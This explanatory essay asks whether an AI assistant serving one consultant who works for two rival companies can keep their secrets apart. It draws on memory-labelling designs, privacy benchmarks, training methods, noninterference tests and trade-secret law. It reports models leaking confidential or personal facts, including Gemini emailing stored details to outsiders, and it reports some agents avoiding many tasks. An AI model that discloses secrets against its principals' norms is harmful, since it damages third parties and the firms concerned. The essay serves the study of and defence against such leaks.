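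The software couldn't check each fact in summaries that merged several conversations, so Liu withheld those summaries from everyone except the assistant's owner. A September follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), limits a merged item's audience to people in every source's audience. For example, only Dana could see a summary of Ben's and Ana's remarks. This is the audience version of taking the stricter label. A deliberate grant can add people to one item's audience, but it doesn't cover anything the assistant later derives from that item.

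In the follow-up, two versions of the system assembled 200,000 contexts across 10,000 synthetic histories, and none contained a forbidden item. Ordinary search without the rule put forbidden items into 82% of its contexts. The follow-up also tested whether the rule makes an assistant less useful.

On the main set of questions, which included many similar facts about other people, the two versions found 97% of the relevant permitted evidence within their top five results. Ordinary search found 67%, because facts about the wrong people took up some of the five places. This result is more informative than the zero, since the rule doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that keeping Birch's files out of a search for Alder might improve Alder's plan, although the test used invented conversations and simple word matching.

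### When Dana is alone with the assistant

The rule does not stop the original leak. Dana asks for Alder's pricing plan in a private conversation, so V(C) = {Dana}. In Liu's system the owner belongs to every audience, because the assistant takes part in conversations on her behalf. That makes {Dana} a subset of every audience, so the software admits everything it remembers from Alder, Birch and Cedar.

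Liu's follow-up explicitly allows every current item into the context window when only the owner is present, on the grounds that "reading widens no audience". That is true while the draft is only on Dana's screen, since she may know all of it. The harm comes when she or the assistant saves the draft in Alder's shared folder. Liu's rule covers what enters the context window but not what the assistant does afterwards.

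One fix would be to count the result's recipients as viewers. If the plan is for Alder's planners, they belong in V(C), and Birch's price cut stays out of the plan. But the software would then need a list of recipients before it searches, and Dana may not have decided who they are. If the software treats everyone as a possible reader, it can use only public information.

Another option would be to treat Dana at Alder and Dana at Birch as different participants, as contextual integrity does. The price cut would then have the audience {Dana at Birch, Ben}, which excludes Dana at Alder. Liu's system maps all of a person's addresses to one participant and puts the owner in every audience. A developer would have to remove both features, but the two-line proof would still hold because it relies on neither. Dana could no longer ask one assistant about everything at once.

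This brings the audience rule close to separate sessions for each employer, and it would have the same weakness. A label records where the software found a piece of text, which may not be where the information came from. If Dana remembers the price cut and types it into an Alder session, the software will treat it as Alder's and every check will pass. The same thing happens if someone at Birch sends the memo to her Alder address by mistake.

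## How well do models keep contexts apart on their own judgement?

When a secret gets past the software's labels, only the model's own judgement can prevent its disclosure. The model might, for example, leave a rival's unannounced price cut out of Alder's plan. To measure how often models manage this, researchers give a model a task along with some information the task requires and some the recipient shouldn't get. They then check what the model writes.

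The violation rate is the share of tests in which the model disclosed anything confidential, and the leakage rate is the share of confidential items that it disclosed. Suppose a model takes 100 tests with four secrets in each, and discloses one secret in 20 of them. Its violation rate is 20%, but its leakage rate is 5%. Birch should care more about the violation rate, because a single sentence about the price cut is enough to do the damage. Researchers don't use the terms consistently, and several papers report a violation rate as "leakage".

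### Office messages

The test closest to Dana's work, *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary office messages. It has 125 tasks, 100 of them prepared with a language model's help. In each, an assistant searches simulated emails, chats and calendars and then writes to somebody. The search normally turns up four items the recipient needs and four the assistant should keep back, such as profit margins, draft contracts or a colleague's performance review.

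The nine models disclosed something confidential in between 15.8% and 50.9% of tasks, and the most any model gave away was 26.7% of the confidential items. OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed something in 27.8% of tasks and gave away 11.2% of the items. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed something in the fewest tasks, but it passed on only 53% of the information recipients needed, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Models that passed on more of the necessary information generally disclosed more secrets too, but the correlation was moderate, at about 0.4, so a model can be useful without disclosing a lot.

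The tasks covered five directions: up to a manager, down to staff, across to a peer, diagonally across the organisation, and out to an external party. Models generally disclosed more to managers than to staff, and less to outsiders than to people inside the company. GPT-5 had a violation rate of 42% with peers and 17% with outsiders. This greater caution with outsiders may not protect Birch, even though Alder is an outside company. When Dana asks for Alder's pricing plan, she is working at Alder and the plan goes to her colleagues there, so it looks like an internal document. The model would have a reason for caution only if it noticed that the memo came from outside Alder.

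The wording of the request also affects how much a model discloses. GPT-5 disclosed more when the instructions asked for a thorough and concrete message. When they listed relevant facts and sources without filtering out the sensitive ones, its violation rate nearly doubled, and it passed on less of what recipients needed. Some of those instructions openly asked for the sensitive facts, so the model was partly doing as it was told. Dana's request for "the best plan you can make from everything you have" puts similar pressure on the assistant, even if she means no harm.

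### Good at the task, bad at discretion

Some agents that are very good at finishing tasks are also among the worst at keeping secrets. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate a person's apps, on 117 scenarios. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, simulates six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Twelve of the agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios, and the average violation rate was 67.9%.

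Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the necessary information in 96.6% of scenarios, more than any other agent, but disclosed something it shouldn't have in 98.3%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 81.2% and 13.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disclosed something it shouldn't have in 18.8% of scenarios, but it avoided 41.9% of the tasks. Among the tasks it attempted, the rate was 32.4%.

These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych used a search program to alter everyday requests and kept the versions that led trial models to both finish the task and leak. The ranking is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 faced the same scenarios, so the large gap between them suggests that Dana's choice of assistant could matter a good deal.

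In the main test, the agents received the apps' contents as text. Goel and Gurevych also had Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 operate the apps themselves in 50 scenarios. Many runs reached the 20-step limit before the agent sent anything. Among the runs that produced a result, Opus disclosed something in 6 of 14 and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Sonnet once put confidential personnel information about three employees into a status update for a colleague.

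In a more debatable case, a user asked Opus to check the to-do list and send Nora the remaining items as a status update. Opus sent all 12, including errands involving a vet and a dry-cleaner. Nora didn't need to know about the vet, but the user had asked for everything left on the list. Vague instructions, which people give all the time, cause some of the violations in such tests as much as poor judgement does.

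### Relevant secrets are the hardest to keep out

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use stored memories selectively. The researchers invented ten people with about 147 facts each, on subjects such as health, money and divorce, and put a person's facts into the context window in the format ChatGPT uses for memories. The model then wrote messages for about 46 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

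Models often stayed on the right subject but disclosed details they should have withheld. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed. Over five attempts, it also disclosed 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other messages contained details with no obvious connection to the request. In one, a model told a landlord that the applicant's nursing licence was suspended, and in another, a model gave a company's benefits coordinator a divorce case number.

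A similar pattern appears when several people share a system of agents. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) wrote 265 scenarios in which a team uses such a system to make a decision, for example about scheduling or a hospital discharge. They labelled each fact by whether the decision required it and who was allowed to know it. The agents wrongly passed on information more often when it looked relevant to the task than when it was clearly unrelated.

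This puts Birch at risk, because few things are more relevant to Alder's spring prices than a rival's spring prices. A Cedar loan file about a bakery would probably stay out of the plan. An average violation rate may therefore overstate the risk to Cedar's secrets and understate the risk to Birch's.

The amount of material also matters. When Fu and colleagues raised the number of items of each kind from one to 12, GPT-5's violation rate rose and it conveyed less of what recipients needed. Its leakage rate fell because each task now contained more secrets, but the lower rate would not help a company whose secret leaked. Longer documents also led to more violations. A search across all three of Dana's tenants would give the assistant more items and longer ones to sort through.

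### A small chance, repeated for a year

Even an assistant that seldom leaks may do so eventually if Dana uses it every day. GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of the facts in CIMemories in a setting where they didn't belong after one task, and 9.6% after 40 tasks. Mireshghallah and colleagues then ran each prompt five times and counted a fact if it leaked in any of the runs, which raised the figure to 25.1%. The same prompt could leak different facts on different runs, so a draft without leaks is weak evidence that the next one won't have any.

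Across the eight models tested, these five-run totals ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba. The 69% is the share of facts that leaked at least once over all the tasks and runs, not the share of messages that contained a leak. GPT-4o had the lowest total, but it also included only 44% of the facts that recipients needed.

A simple calculation shows how small chances add up. Suppose every task for Alder has the same chance p of disclosing Birch's price cut, and the tasks are independent, so that a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one leak in n tasks is then:

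1 − (1 − p)^n

If Dana gives the assistant 20 Alder tasks a week for 50 weeks, n is 1,000. If the chance of a leak is one in 1,000 per task, the chance of at least one leak during the year is about 63%. If it is one in 10,000 per task, the yearly chance is nearly 10%. To keep the yearly chance below 1%, the chance per task would have to be about one in 100,000. A tester would need to run roughly 300,000 tasks without a leak to be 95% confident of a rate that low. These benchmarks contain a few hundred scenarios at most.

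The results for GPT-5 show how far the assumptions can be off. If the risk is 0.1% for one task, the formula gives 3.9% after 40 tasks. The measured figure was 9.6%, so some tasks must have been riskier than the first. If the risk is 9.6% for one run, the formula gives 40% over five runs, but the measured figure was 25.1%. The risk was concentrated in certain facts, which leaked repeatedly while others stayed safe. Dana's risk is probably just as uneven, since most of her Alder tasks have nothing to do with prices and a few, like the pricing plan, carry nearly all the danger. The 63% is therefore only an illustration of her risk.

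The chance of a violation per task may also grow over time. When Mireshghallah and colleagues added more memories that a task didn't need, GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but it used the necessary memories no better. Another benchmark, *PersistBench* (2026), tests whether stored memories turn up in unrelated tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues, it uses its own labels instead of contextual integrity and also tests whether memories make an assistant agree too readily with its user.

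### When several people read the answer

A pricing plan usually has several readers, and the assistant has to consider what each of them is allowed to know. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in 562 invented group chats between coworkers. Each assistant spoke for one person and had notes about that person's private circumstances, such as a health condition or family responsibilities. A coworker then asked it a practical question, and a careless answer could reveal those circumstances.

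Ruzzetti and colleagues compared these group chats with private ones, where only the person asking would see the reply. In both versions, they told the model who shouldn't learn the secret. GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 14.2% of the private chats and 26.7% of the group chats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups. When the models weren't told who shouldn't learn the secret, GPT-5.5 disclosed it in 49.0% of the group chats and Gemini in 39.1%.

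The smaller open models did worse, with violation rates of 58% to 69% without a warning. Some people run such models on their own computers so that no outside provider receives their data. That would solve Birch's problem with Dana's provider, but the local model might be more likely to put Birch's secret into a message to Alder.

To find out why models leaked, Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked them, for 200 of the chats, who was taking part, who already knew the secret and whether it was suitable for the group. Llama models often lost track of who was in the chat. GPT-5.5 and Gemini more often misjudged what the whole group should know, or answered every question correctly and leaked the secret anyway. Dana therefore can't test her assistant just by asking whether Birch's price cut is confidential, because it may answer correctly and still use the price cut in the next draft.

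### Products with memory

Products add their own software for storing and retrieving memories, so tests of a model alone can miss part of the risk. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) examined ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026, they used free accounts to pose as two invented people, each with about 83 personal facts, and mentioned those facts while asking for help with everyday tasks.

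ChatGPT stored 80.7% of the facts and Claude 31.3%, though nobody had asked them to remember anything. The products stored more when pasted text contained phrases such as "remember this", with Copilot's share rising from 39.8% to 65.1% and Claude's to 47.0%. Such phrases are common in work emails. If Dana pastes in a message from Birch that says "remember, prices drop in March" and asks for a summary, the assistant might also store the price cut as a memory.

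Users couldn't see everything that a product had kept. After ordinary conversations, the products revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the facts when asked about them than they showed on their memory pages. Jarin and colleagues then deleted all the chats and memories and waited 48 hours. On average, ChatGPT still disclosed the correct fact in 17.8% of its answers, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. The researchers had chosen unusual details so that a correct answer would point to stored data, but a product could still guess some facts with few possible answers, such as whether somebody drinks. Even allowing for lucky guesses, an empty memory page when Dana leaves Birch would be weak evidence that the assistant has kept nothing.

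Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an assistant could leak stored facts by email. They used Gemini because it was the only one of the five that would send a message on its own in their experiments. Gemini sent facts from its memory to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 facts at least once, including a home address and details of a miscarriage. None of these facts appeared in the conversation that led to the email. The prompts were meant to trigger a disclosure, so 31.9% is not the rate for ordinary use. The test does show that a commercial product can email a stored secret to an outsider without a human reading the message first.

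### The test nobody has run

No published benchmark appears to cover a person who works for two competing companies. Gupta and colleagues discuss 15 benchmarks besides their own and describe none of that kind. In PAC-Bench, one of the 15, two agents work together under stated privacy rules, but each agent has a different owner. CI-Work includes commercial secrets, such as the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation, but its assistant always works for one employer. In CIMemories and MuPPET, the secrets are personal and mostly belong to the user.

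Dana's case differs from these tests in ways that probably make a leak more likely. The secret belongs to Birch, and Dana, who gives the instructions, might benefit if the assistant used it. The memo closely matches the request, and the finished plan looks like an ordinary Alder document. An obvious label on Birch's memo would make a leak less likely, since many of the secrets in these tests carry no label. Nobody has measured how these factors combine. A team could do so fairly easily by adding a rival's files to CI-Work's tasks.

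The existing figures also depend on models that wrote much of the test material and judged the answers. Fu and colleagues asked three office workers to check a fifth of their tasks. The workers agreed with the labels for between 82.5% and 95% of the items, so people don't fully agree on what counts as a secret. The judging model agreed with most of the workers 88% of the time. In 38 of the 43 disagreements it had missed a disclosure, which suggests that the true disclosure rates are somewhat higher. The judge in CIMemories was stricter and counted a fact as disclosed only if the message stated it in full, so it would have missed a phrase like "expected discounting by a competitor".

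Most of the tests also leave out how memory builds up. CIMemories supplies a fixed set of memories, and AgentCIBench has no long-term memory. Dana's assistant would write notes about Alder's plan and might retrieve them weeks later at Birch. Gupta and colleagues did let agents write to memory. This helped the agents stick to information that suited the task, but it also led them to share more information with people who weren't allowed to have it.

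Many of the tested models are old. CIMemories tested models from 2025 and earlier, and CI-Work used several of the same ones. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in MuPPET and AgentCIBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were available by June 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Claude Opus 4.7's results give some reason to expect improvement. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same period, had the highest violation rate of the 15 agents, and Fu and colleagues found that the largest of three GPT-4.1 models leaked the most. They suggest that small models sometimes overlook a secret in a long document and so don't disclose it. Employers therefore have reason to test a more capable model before assuming it will leak less.

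### Instructions and checks

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful. In CIMemories, stricter instructions made GPT-5 disclose fewer inappropriate facts, but it also left out more of the facts that recipients needed. More specific instructions can work better. PrivacyChecker, a method that Ruzzetti and colleagues tested, splits the decision about what to share into explicit steps. Goel and Gurevych tried a prompt that made the agent name the recipient and list what that recipient should receive before it wrote anything.

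| Remedy | Tested by | Model | Violation rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General privacy instruction | Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 21.3% | 93.0% → 81.0% |
| Reasoning about sender, recipient and each item | Fu and colleagues | GPT-5 | 27.8% → 22.1% | 93.0% → 84.9% |
| Strict privacy instruction | Ruzzetti and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 49.0% → 9.3% | 82.0% → 65.8% |
| PrivacyChecker | Ruzzetti and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 49.0% → 12.9% | 82.0% → 71.9% |
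| Naming the recipient first | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | 51.7% → 16.2% | 63.2% → 86.3% |
| Separate model that edits the draft | Goel and Gurevych | Average of three | 37.7% → 10.2% | 63.3% → 22.5% |

Each team measured usefulness differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable. The violation rate for naming the recipient excludes tasks the agent avoided, so it starts higher than the rate for the separate editing model.

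Naming the recipient is the only remedy in the table that made the agents more useful. Listing what Alder's planners need may make it easier for a model to include those items and leave out the rest. But the test may overstate the benefit, because Goel and Gurevych selected scenarios that provoked leaks, which left plenty of room for improvement. Their separate editing model removed secrets effectively, but it wasn't given the task and also deleted much of the necessary information.

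Small models benefited less from general instructions. The strict instruction lowered Llama 3 8B's violation rate only from 58.3% to 54.4%. PrivacyChecker lowered it to 22.2%, but the share of useful answers fell from 67.3% to 50.4%. Extra reasoning had mixed results. In CIMemories, the reasoning version of a Qwen model disclosed less than the ordinary version and was about as useful. In CI-Work, giving GPT-5 more reasoning effort made little difference.

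Dana could add an instruction today to name the recipient, and it would probably help. But even the lowest violation rate in the table is 9.3%, far above the one in 100,000 that would make a leak unlikely over a year of work. These tests are harder than most office tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for Birch to rely on a prompt alone.

### Training the model to withhold

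Developers can also train models to keep contexts apart. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) highlights research that used this method with only 700 invented examples. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, an established test of how assistants handle private information when they act for someone.

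*It Takes Two* (2026) gives the score that this training used:

score = (needed items included ÷ all needed items) − (forbidden items included ÷ all forbidden items)

A perfect answer scores 1. An answer that includes everything or nothing scores 0, so the model has to be selective to do well. However, the score doesn't show which items the model got wrong. An answer with all the needed items and half of the forbidden ones scores 0.5, as does an answer with half of the needed items and no forbidden ones.

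*It Takes Two* proposes a method called SelfCI, which gives the model more detailed feedback:

1. The training examples state which items the task needs and which the model should withhold. The model writes a reason for each of these decisions.
2. The same model then plays two teachers. One has the reasons for sharing in its context window, and the other has the reasons for withholding.
3. The model writes an answer without seeing the reasons. At every word, or piece of a word, each teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next.
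4. Training moves the model towards words that both teachers consider likely.

For each possible next word, the target is proportional to:

P(sharing teacher)^λ × P(withholding teacher)^(1 − λ)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between usefulness and discretion. If λ is one half, and the sharing teacher gives a word a probability of 0.5 while the withholding teacher gives it 0.02, the weighted product is 0.1. If both teachers give another word 0.4, its weighted product is 0.4, so the model learns to make that word more likely than the first. In Dana's case, the withholding teacher would give a low probability to words that reveal Birch's price cut, while both teachers would give a fairly high probability to words about Alder's own sales.

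*It Takes Two* reports tests on several open models with between four and eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. SelfCI consistently did better than reinforcement learning at including what a task needed while withholding the rest. It also did better in tests where the model used tools or had accumulated private information. Leading commercial models are probably far larger, so it is uncertain how much they would gain. The training examples concern an assistant that handles its user's information, so developers would need different examples to teach a model that Birch's plans are off limits at Alder. Somebody would also have to decide which items in those examples are off limits.

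*Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how harmless fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can make models worse at judging what to share. A model that has learned to be more helpful may start adding remembered details that nobody asked for, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. If Alder had a model fine-tuned to write better sales documents, the new version might leak more even though the documents improved. Checking the writing quality wouldn't reveal the problem, so Alder would need to repeat the leak tests every time it or the provider changed the model.

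## Can a secret cross over without being stated?

The assistant can harm Birch without mentioning it in Alder's pricing plan, for example by recommending an early discount because of Birch's memo. A leak test that searches the plan for confidential facts would miss this, because the assistant used the secret without disclosing it.

Some cases fall between disclosure and use. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (Salha-Galvan and Xu, 2026) uses the term "behavioural leakage" for private information that outsiders can work out from what a system recommends or does. If Alder's head of sales knows that Dana also works for Birch, an unusually early discount might let her guess the reason for it.

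### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a definition that covers both use and disclosure. On a computer shared by several groups of people, one group is noninterfering with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would leave the second group's outputs unchanged. In Dana's case, noninterference means that people at Alder would see the same thing if Birch's secrets were different.

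To check this, a tester can run the same request with and without the memo and compare the assistant's plans. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of the same request can give different plans. The tester therefore has to compare how often each kind of plan appears.

*PACE* (2026) gives a version of the definition for AI agents. If two context windows differ only in a secret, no observer should be able to tell the resulting outputs apart by more than a small margin, δ. For any group A of possible plans, this means:

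|P(plan is in A, with the memo) − P(plan is in A, without it)| ≤ δ

For example, if A is "plans that recommend a price below $408", such plans should be about equally common with and without the memo. *PACE* describes a system that restricts agents' use of tools, and it uses this definition as a standard that the system does not meet.

### An invented test

To test the assistant, someone could fix the model version, Dana's request and Alder's files, and then run the task 100 times with Birch's memo in the context window and 100 times without it. Each run needs a new session, so that no run can affect the next. These results are invented:

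| | With Birch's memo | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that mention Birch | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Average recommended price | $404 | $412 |
| Standard deviation of the price | $12 | $12 |
| Plans recommending less than $408 | 63 | 37 |

The average price differs by $8. The standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(12² ÷ 100 + 12² ÷ 100) ≈ $1.70

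The gap is nearly five times the standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. Although no plan mentions the memo, it lowered Alder's price.

A single plan gives only a weak hint. Someone who guessed that the assistant had seen the memo whenever the price was below $408 would be right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The gap between 63% and 37% means δ would have to be at least 0.26. If the guesser could average 25 plans produced in the same way, and the prices followed a bell curve, the guess would be right about 95% of the time. But Birch loses even if nobody guesses, because Alder is already charging less.

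Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. With the same spread of prices, a tester would need about 35 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an $8 shift, but about 2,300 of each kind for a $1 shift.

Removing the memo also shortens the context, which could change the plan by itself. A careful tester would therefore add a third set of runs with an equally long Birch document about something harmless, or with a memo that announces a price rise. If Alder's recommended price falls after one memo and rises after the other, the memo's content is affecting the recommendation. The tester should also compare dates, refusals and the actions the assistant takes, because these can change even if the average price doesn't.

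### Refusals and gaps

An assistant that refuses to discuss spring prices can reveal that there is a secret, much as a bank does if it puts a company on its restricted list too early. Noninterference requires the assistant to respond the same way whether or not it has a secret to protect. The simplest way to do this is to keep the memo out of Alder's session, so the assistant has no reason to refuse.

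A formal proof may not cover this route. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) provides a computer-checked proof of noninterference for programs that call language models, but the guarantee is "termination-insensitive", meaning it doesn't cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

Models can also leave a subtler gap. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. When asked directly, all eight refused every time. The researchers then gave them ordinary tasks, such as writing a list of four-digit numbers, and trained small language models to guess the secret from the answers. For each combination of model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers to each prompt.

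The guesser recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It got 82% of Opus's four-digit secrets exactly right, where a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance. These are the best results across many prompts and guessing methods. Secrets of four or more digits did not leak measurably from GPT-5.4 nano or Grok 4.1 Fast.

The likely explanation is that the models avoided the protected number, so the guesser could infer it from its absence from the lists. When the researchers put several numbers in the context window and protected only one, the guesser recovered that one and did no better than chance on the others. Stricter instructions could make the leak worse. With a one-line instruction, the guesser did no better than chance on Opus's digits, but with a long, emphatic policy it got 64% of them right. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro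 avoided the number however the researchers phrased the instruction.

A long table of possible prices written for Alder could have a similar gap at Birch's planned price. The practical risk is small, though, because somebody at Alder would have to collect many outputs and train a model to guess the price from them, and open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing about the numbers. The result is still a reason not to rely on secrecy instructions.

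Fairoze and colleagues ran another experiment that is closer to the pricing plan. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 stored memories about one invented person and asked it to do everyday writing tasks. A small model then tried to tell from the text whether a particular memory had been in the context window. It detected 64% of the memories that were there and wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't, an advantage of about 32 percentage points. A language model that looked only for stated facts had an advantage of 6 points. Some of the memories appeared in the text, so the 32 points don't measure unstated influence alone, but the gap between the two methods suggests that checking only for stated facts misses a good deal. The test covered only one profile and one model.

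### Harmless facts that add up

An assistant can work out a secret that no document contains. Suppose Birch calls its price cut "Heron" in everyday messages. Someone asks Dana by email to keep 12 March free for Heron, and another email confirms that a printer will deliver new price labels for Heron. Neither email mentions a price change, but an assistant that remembers both can infer one and its date.

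Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, tested this with MemJoin, a set of 288 invented cases. Each case spreads the clues to a private fact over several sessions, and the researchers checked that no single session was enough to establish it. In one case, the user gives the date of an appointment, later mentions a booking code, and later still comes across a directory in which the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. The assistant then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require combining the clues, such as writing a packing list.

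The experiment covered six memory systems. For each case, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote three answers. It was instructed not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers linked the right person to the service, place and date. That happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full conversations. It never happened when the model received no history. With other answering models, the range across the memory systems was 0.7% to 20.1%.

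The memory systems did better than the full conversations partly because they lost or failed to retrieve some clues. They may also have made some secrets easier to piece together. With A-Mem, which organises memories as linked notes, the model disclosed the secret in 40 cases, including 15 where it had not done so when it read the full conversations.

The links between clues mattered at least as much as the clues themselves. In 207 cases, Yang and colleagues replaced names and codes that appeared in several records with separate labels, but left the service, place and date visible. The disclosure rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, another memory system. In Birch's case, the word "Heron" is the link. Birch's finance director might approve releasing a date for scheduling and a printer's invoice for the accounts, and each decision would be reasonable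 by itself. Whoever approves a release therefore needs to know what the recipient already has.

Instructions didn't reliably prevent disclosures here either. A stronger privacy warning roughly halved MemGPT's disclosure rate but lowered A-Mem's only from 13.9% to 13.2%. Retrieving only one record eliminated the disclosures, but A-Mem's answers then completed the task in 13% of cases, down from 20%. Having a second model edit the answers removed nearly all disclosures, but that model had a list of what each task permitted, which somebody would have to write for Alder's plan.

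Summaries can hide where an inference came from. After reading Alder's sales figures and Birch's memo, the assistant might store the sentence "battery prices will probably soften in March". The sentence names no company, so unless it is stored with the labels of both sources, the assistant would treat it as harmless in a later session at Alder.

*Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) argues that European law struggles with such chains because it examines one step or one system at a time. The paper calls a harm "compositional" if each step is lawful by itself, the harm would not occur if any step were missing, and the result violates the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information.

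KC and colleagues give the example of a cancer survivor who may, under national law, keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The person tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital check-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The paper makes a legal argument and reports no experiments, and its first condition is open to dispute. KC and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot's use of the conversation may already break the rule that companies may use personal data only for compatible purposes.

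The price cut probably doesn't meet that condition, because Dana broke her contract by giving the memo to her own assistant. The definition fits better if Birch and Alder have both approved the assistant and each of its connectors. Each approval could then be sound, but together they could still let Birch's plans influence Alder's prices.

### Habits that travel

Assistants also store traits, such as a user's impatience or dislike of spending money. Suppose Dana remarks while working for Birch that she would rather lose profit than lose a customer. That is Birch's strategy, but the assistant records it as Dana's preference. Months later, while filling in a form in Alder's pricing software, it sets the maximum discount higher than it otherwise would. Birch's strategy has now affected Alder through a number that perhaps nobody will look at.

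*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in eight models, using 105 invented scenarios in which the assistant had to choose settings for a professional tool. The assistant's memory contained either nothing about the user's habits, harmless information, or a trait from the user's private life. For example, remembering that a user skims novels shouldn't lead the assistant to choose a "quick" check instead of a thorough one before merging a large product catalogue. This is a noninterference test, and the harmless memories are the extra control described above, since they show how much the mere presence of text affects the choice.

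Depending on the model, between 38% and 83% of the critical settings changed for the worse with the trait memories, compared with 5% to 12% with harmless memories. The scenarios are deliberately extreme, since a language model rewrote them repeatedly to make GPT-5.2 change its settings as much as possible. But the effect did not depend entirely on that tailoring. When the researchers swapped in memories written for other scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

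Storage made the problem harder to correct. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often kept a user's preference as a general rule and dropped the setting in which the user had expressed it. The model then had no information to show that the preference belonged to a different setting.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, ran the same 105 scenarios on six models with three memory systems and OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can run on their own computers. They scored the results differently, so their failure rates are not comparable with the earlier ones. The models failed in 22.9% to 54.3% of scenarios without memory and in 37.1% to 97.1% with it. The average failure rate across the six models rose from 39% without memory to between 61% and 76% with it, depending on the memory system.

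Testing only with memory would greatly overstate its effect on Llama 3.3, which failed in 71.4% of scenarios with the memory system Mem0 but also in 54.3% without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate rose more, from 22.9% to 91.4%.

In Dabas and colleagues' test, telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with harmless memories. A filter that removed irrelevant memories before they reached the model worked perfectly on these scenarios, but on 50 harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. Filtering by relevance also wouldn't keep out Birch's price cut, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a memory can closely match a request even when it shouldn't influence the answer.

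### Inevitable disclosure

US courts have argued for decades about whether people can avoid using what they know. In 1994 William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. He knew PepsiCo's "pricing architecture", which would have let a competitor anticipate its prices and undercut them. His contract forbade him to disclose such information or "make use of" it. He promised to comply, but a court barred him from starting the job until after May 1995. The Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the order in *PepsiCo v. Redmond*.

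PepsiCo only had to show that Redmond's new job would "inevitably" lead him to rely on its secrets, according to Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005), which adds that he had never signed a non-compete agreement. It didn't have to prove that he had taken or used anything. FindLaw's *Ways to Keep Trade Secret Litigation From Becoming Inevitable* quotes the court's view that he could avoid relying on PepsiCo's secrets only with an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It also counted against him that he had misled colleagues at PepsiCo about the new job.

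Someone acting in good faith may still be influenced by a secret. Thomson Reuters (2026) quotes a Massachusetts federal court that expected another employee to be influenced "inevitably, even if inadvertently" by what he knew, whether or not he believed he was keeping the secrets.

The doctrine can prevent people from working in their own field because of what they know, a tension the judges in *PepsiCo* acknowledged. A federal court in Oregon counted seventeen states that appeared to have adopted it in some form and five that appeared to have rejected it, according to the National Law Review. California doesn't accept it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act takes a middle position. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a court may place conditions on someone's new job only if there is evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just evidence of what the person knows.

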